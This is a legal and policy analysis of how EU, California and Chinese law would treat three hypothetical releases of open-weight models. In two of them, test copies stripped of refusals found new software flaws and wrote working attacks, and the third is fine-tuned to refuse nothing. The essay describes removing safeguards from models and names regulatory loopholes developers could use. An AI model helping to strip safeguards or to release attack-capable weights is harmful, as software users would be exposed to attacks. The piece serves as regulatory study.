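Suppose three developers want to release dangerous models in December 2026. An American company with revenue of $40 billion has trained a model with 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP and wants to publish the weights. A Chinese laboratory with revenue of $300 million wants to publish a model with 2.5 trillion parameters that took 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train. Each of these two developers trained the refusals out of a test copy of its model, and the copy then found previously unknown flaws in widely used software and wrote working attacks on them. The third developer, a small team, has used 10²³ FLOP to further train a model that someone else published, and wants to post a version that refuses nothing.

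The American company has signed the EU's Code of Practice, and its own framework requires strong safeguards for a model this good at hacking. The laboratory has not signed the Code and has no office in Europe.

### How close the cases are to real models

The table compares the two invented models with real open-weight ones. The thresholds are 10²⁵ FLOP in the EU, 10²⁶ FLOP in California, and 2 trillion parameters or 10²⁶ FLOP in China's draft export catalogue.

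| Model | Parameters | Training compute (FLOP) | Lines crossed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 | 1 trillion | 3.0 × 10²⁴ | None |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | 9.7 × 10²⁴ | None |
| Nvidia's Nemotron-4 340B | 340 billion | 1.8 × 10²⁵ | EU |
| Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B | 2.4 trillion | 0.9 to 1.9 × 10²⁵ | China, perhaps EU |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 1.0 to 2.1 × 10²⁵ | China, perhaps EU |
| Llama 3.1-405B | 405 billion | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | EU |
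| The Chinese laboratory's model | 2.5 trillion | 6 × 10²⁵ | China and EU |
| The American company's model | Not specified | 3 × 10²⁶ | EU, California and China, though Chinese law does not apply to the release |

Epoch AI estimated the figures for Nemotron and Llama from their parameters and training data. The figures for the Chinese models come from the formula C ≈ 6 × P × D and leave out later training. Moonshot trained Kimi K2 on 15.5 trillion tokens, according to its technical report *Kimi K2* (2025), and DeepSeek used 33 trillion for V4-Pro. The ranges for Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8 assume an amount of text between those two. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, the model card, gives 104 billion active parameters, so the model would reach the EU's threshold at

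10²⁵ ÷ (6 × 104 billion) ≈ 16 trillion tokens,

barely more than Moonshot used for K2. It would need about 160 trillion to reach California's.

The Chinese laboratory's model therefore took roughly three to six times as much compute as Kimi K3 probably did. The American company's model is comparable in compute to a closed flagship. Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok-3 took 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train and, in a separate forecast, expected about 30 models above 10²⁶ by the start of 2027. Outsiders cannot tell whether Meta's or Amazon's newest open-weight models are that large.

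Estimates of training compute can be badly wrong for models whose developers disclose little. Epoch AI sometimes infers compute from benchmark scores, and when it tested this method on models with known compute, its estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. It estimated 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP for Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B, but the true figure was 7.9 × 10²⁴. A regulator relying on that estimate would have wrongly placed the model above the EU's threshold.

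Parameter counts are also uncertain until the weights are released. On 11 August 2026 the Chinese news site TMTPost reported in *Ten-trillion-parameter models are destined to be locked in a cage* that Qwen 3.8 had 3.5 trillion parameters. Two days later Alibaba published a version with 2.4 trillion. Both figures are above the draft's threshold, but an error that large could easily put a smaller model on the wrong side of it.

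### The answers side by side

| Release | Question | EU | California | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American company | Is it covered? | Yes, unless it excludes the EU | Yes | No |
| | What must it do before release? | Notify the Commission, test altered copies, reduce the risk and report to the AI Office | Publish a framework and a report, which might leave out the hacking result | Nothing |
| | Who could refuse? | Only the company | No state official, but perhaps the federal Commerce Department | Nobody |
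| | What follows a breach? | A fine of up to $1.2 billion | A penalty of up to $1 million per violation | Nothing |
| | What can officials do afterwards? | Ask the company to withdraw the model and press hosting sites to delete it | Sue, which affects later releases | Hold back public chatbots built on it |
| Chinese laboratory | Is it covered? | Yes, unless it excludes the EU | No | Yes, because of the model's size |
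| | What must it do before release? | The same as the American company | Nothing | Register, with no safety test |
| | Who could refuse? | Only the laboratory | Nobody | The Ministry of Commerce, informally |
| | What follows a breach? | A fine of up to €15 million, which is hard to collect | Nothing | No stated penalty |
| | What can officials do afterwards? | Press hosting sites and European companies | Nothing under SB 53 | Hold back public chatbots built on it |
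| Small team | Is it covered? | Usually no, but perhaps if the original model has no systemic risk | No | Perhaps, if the team is in China |
| | What must it do before release? | Nothing, or write a copyright policy and a data summary | Nothing | Perhaps register |
| | Who could refuse? | Nobody | Nobody | The Ministry of Commerce, informally, if the team registers |
| | What follows a breach? | Nothing, or a fine of up to €15 million | Nothing | No stated penalty |
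| | What can officials do afterwards? | Ask hosting sites to delete it | Nothing under SB 53 | Hold back public chatbots built on it |

### The American company

The company trained its model with 30 times the computing power set as the EU's threshold, so it is the provider of a model with systemic risk. It had to notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that the training run would cross the threshold. Large-scale cyberattacks are one of the four risks the Code requires providers to assess, so independent evaluators must also test the model. The company may proceed only if it finds the risk acceptable. Its framework requires strong safeguards, and the ones that work against hacking stop working once someone downloads the weights. Under the Code, the company can therefore sell access to the model but can't publish the weights.

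It is less certain that publishing would break the AI Act itself, because Article 55 does not expressly forbid a release. The Commission could argue that publishing a model known to be dangerous, without working safeguards, is a clear failure to mitigate the risk. The company's best defence is that criminals can already download GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro. The strength of that defence depends on how much better the company's own model is at hacking, and the company would have to give the AI Office the test results that show this. No court has ruled on the question.

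The company can also avoid the argument by excluding the EU from distribution and use, but it would lose its European business. Any European company that sold a product built on the model would then be responsible for the risk assessment, which it would be poorly equipped to carry out.

In California the company must publish its framework and a report by the time it uploads the weights, but the report might not have to mention the hacking result. Large developers must summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, and Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) explains that SB 53 counts a cyberattack as catastrophic only if the model acts without "meaningful human oversight". An attack that a criminal directs step by step may therefore not count.

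A careful lawyer would still advise disclosure. The definition covers foreseeable risks, and anyone who downloads a model that writes working attacks can also leave it running on its own. Kimi K3, a weaker model, finished a simulated network attack unaided in one of ten attempts. The Attorney General would have to show that an unsupervised attack could foreseeably kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy $1 billion of property. That would be hard to show, but the claim is not absurd for a model that finds unknown flaws in common software. The upload would also break the company's own framework, and therefore the law, unless the company rewrote the framework first.

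The possible penalties are very different. Three per cent of $40 billion is $1.2 billion, or 1,200 times California's maximum for a single violation.

Only federal officials might be able to stop the upload beforehand. The Commerce Department could send the company a letter requiring an export licence for the weights, as it did in June for access to Anthropic's models. Mayer Brown calls that use of the department's powers novel. A letter about weights would have a stronger legal basis, though the company could still contest it in court. Commerce would also have to know about the model in time. Accepting the government's voluntary preview would give officials the evidence they need to stop the release, so a company that expects such a letter has a reason to decline the preview and upload without warning.

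Chinese law does not apply to the release, since the technology is not leaving China. It would apply only if someone used the model to serve the mainland public.

After the upload, the company could still help by telling software makers about the flaws its testers found, but telling them earlier would do more good because they need time to write and deliver fixes. None of the three sets of rules specifies a waiting period between the test and the release.

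### The Chinese laboratory

The laboratory's model is at 60% of the compute threshold in China's draft catalogue, but it has more than 2 trillion parameters, so the laboratory must register it before uploading the weights. The laboratory can complete the form without mentioning that its model writes attacks.

Announcement No. 48 gives officials no power to reject a registration. But *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) quotes the state broadcaster's commentary account as saying that the two companies "obtained open-source and overseas licensing rights" by registering. That wording suggests permission, and a company that thinks it needs permission will probably wait if an official calls with questions. This informal pressure is the strongest check on the laboratory under any of the three sets of rules, though officials would have to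 learn about the hacking result from a source other than the registration.

The draft would prohibit exports of technology with which AI generates malicious code, but only restrict AI that helps to find vulnerabilities. The laboratory's model does both. The ministry's spokesperson described the prohibited item in two slightly different ways, one of which refers to AI driving the work autonomously. If the prohibition requires autonomy, a general model that writes malware when a person asks would probably stay on the restricted list and get the automatic licence, while a model that produces malware unprompted might not. The ministries have not settled this.

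For now the distinction hardly matters, because the Ministry of Commerce requires registration for every technology in the announcement's annex, including those it plans to prohibit. Read literally, the announcement lets a company register and export a technology today that the final catalogue would ban. The controls will not cover technology that is already open-source, so a laboratory that fears its model will be prohibited has a good reason to publish it before the catalogue is final.

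The laboratory could also build its next model with 1.9 trillion parameters and the same compute, so that only the draft's third test, a place in the world's top ten, would cover it. *Kimi K3*, Lambert's July 2026 analysis for Interconnects, ranked Moonshot third and Z.ai fifth among laboratories by their best models, so a stronger successor would probably qualify. But that ranking counts one model per laboratory, and a ranking that counted every version of Claude and GPT separately might push a Chinese model out of the top ten.

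California's SB 53 does not apply to the laboratory, whatever its testers found, because its model's training compute is 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP below the threshold. Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) notes that later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning count towards the total. A long further round of training could therefore bring the model under the law. Even then, the laboratory would not have to summarise catastrophic risks, because its revenue is too low, and it would face no civil penalties.

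Of the three sets of rules, the EU's require the most of the laboratory and are the hardest to enforce against it. At six times the threshold, the model has systemic risk, so the laboratory must meet the same notice, testing, safeguard and security requirements as the American company, and must also appoint a representative in the EU. It has not signed the Code, so it would have to show compliance in another way. Three per cent of its revenue is $9 million, so its fine is capped at the fixed €15 million. The Commission would struggle to collect any of that because the laboratory has no European assets.

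Chinese export rules could also hinder a European test. The Commission can demand access to the model, including the copy without refusals. Sending those weights to Brussels would probably count as exporting a listed technology, so the laboratory would have to register first. Once the catalogue is final, it would need a licence. The automatic licence covers open-source release, joint research abroad and a few other situations, but not handing a model to a foreign regulator. API access does not count as an export, so the laboratory could let officials query that copy on its own servers. British and American testers had similar access to Kimi K3 before its release, and could run only some of their tests.

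Once the model's files are public, the Chinese ministries have no procedure for recalling them. The Commission can order a recall, but the laboratory can ignore it. The Commission could then only try to persuade hosting sites to delete the model and European companies to stop using it.

### The small team

The team's 10²³ FLOP would take one Nvidia H100 chip about 28,000 hours at full speed, or a hundred of them about 12 days. Removing a model's refusals takes far less compute. With 10²³ FLOP, the team could train a model like Kimi K3 on about 160 billion tokens, enough to teach it hacking skills that the original developer had tried to leave out.

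If the team starts from the Chinese laboratory's model, the EU's one-third limit for modifying it is 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, 200 times what the team used. The team is therefore not a provider and has no duties, unless officials depart from the limit, which is only indicative.

The result can change if the team does not know the original compute. Two fallback limits then apply, as WilmerHale's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) sets out:

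| Original model | Fallback limit (FLOP) | The team's 10²³ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Has systemic risk | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | Under the limit, so no duties |
| Has no systemic risk | 3.3 × 10²² | Three times the limit, so the team becomes a provider |

A team can therefore alter a dangerous model without taking on any obligations, yet may become a provider by altering a harmless one. The limits are based on the idea that a modification matters in proportion to its size relative to the original training, which makes sense for adding abilities but not for removing safeguards. The team may not even know which limit applies, because the Commission had not published a list of models with systemic risk by early December.

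Becoming a provider would change little for the team. A modifier's duties cover only the modification, according to Orrick's note on the guidelines, *EU Commission* (2025). If the team publishes under an open licence, it would need a copyright policy and a summary of the text it used for fine-tuning. It could meet both duties and still post a model that refuses nothing. A hobby project might have neither duty, because the Act covers uploads that are part of a commercial activity.

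The one exception, since 2 December, is the EU's ban on systems that make sexual images of real people. It could apply regardless of compute if the original model generates images and the team posts it as a usable application. Weights posted without an application are harder to fit under the ban because it covers systems.

Under California's definitions, if the team had started from the American company's model, the altered copy would arguably still be a frontier model, because the count of computing power includes the original training run. But neither the team nor the American company would be responsible for the copy.

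The original model is public and outside the export controls. The announcement does not address modified copies, so it is unclear whether the altered weights would count as already public for a team in China. The new version has never been published and still has 2.5 trillion parameters, so the ministries could say that the team must register it.

Of the authorities in the three jurisdictions, only the Cyberspace Administration has routine tests that would block this version. A company offering it to the mainland public as a chatbot would have to file it, and it would fail the refusal test because it refuses nothing. But the team would have no reason to file a model it only gives away.

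Hosting sites can delete the files under their own terms of use. An official would have trouble telling them that the files are illegal content, because the team has probably broken no rule. The original developer may have a better claim if its licence forbids removing the safeguards, because it can then demand that the sites take the copy down for breach. A developer that chose the MIT licence, as DeepSeek did for V4-Pro, gave up that claim when it published.
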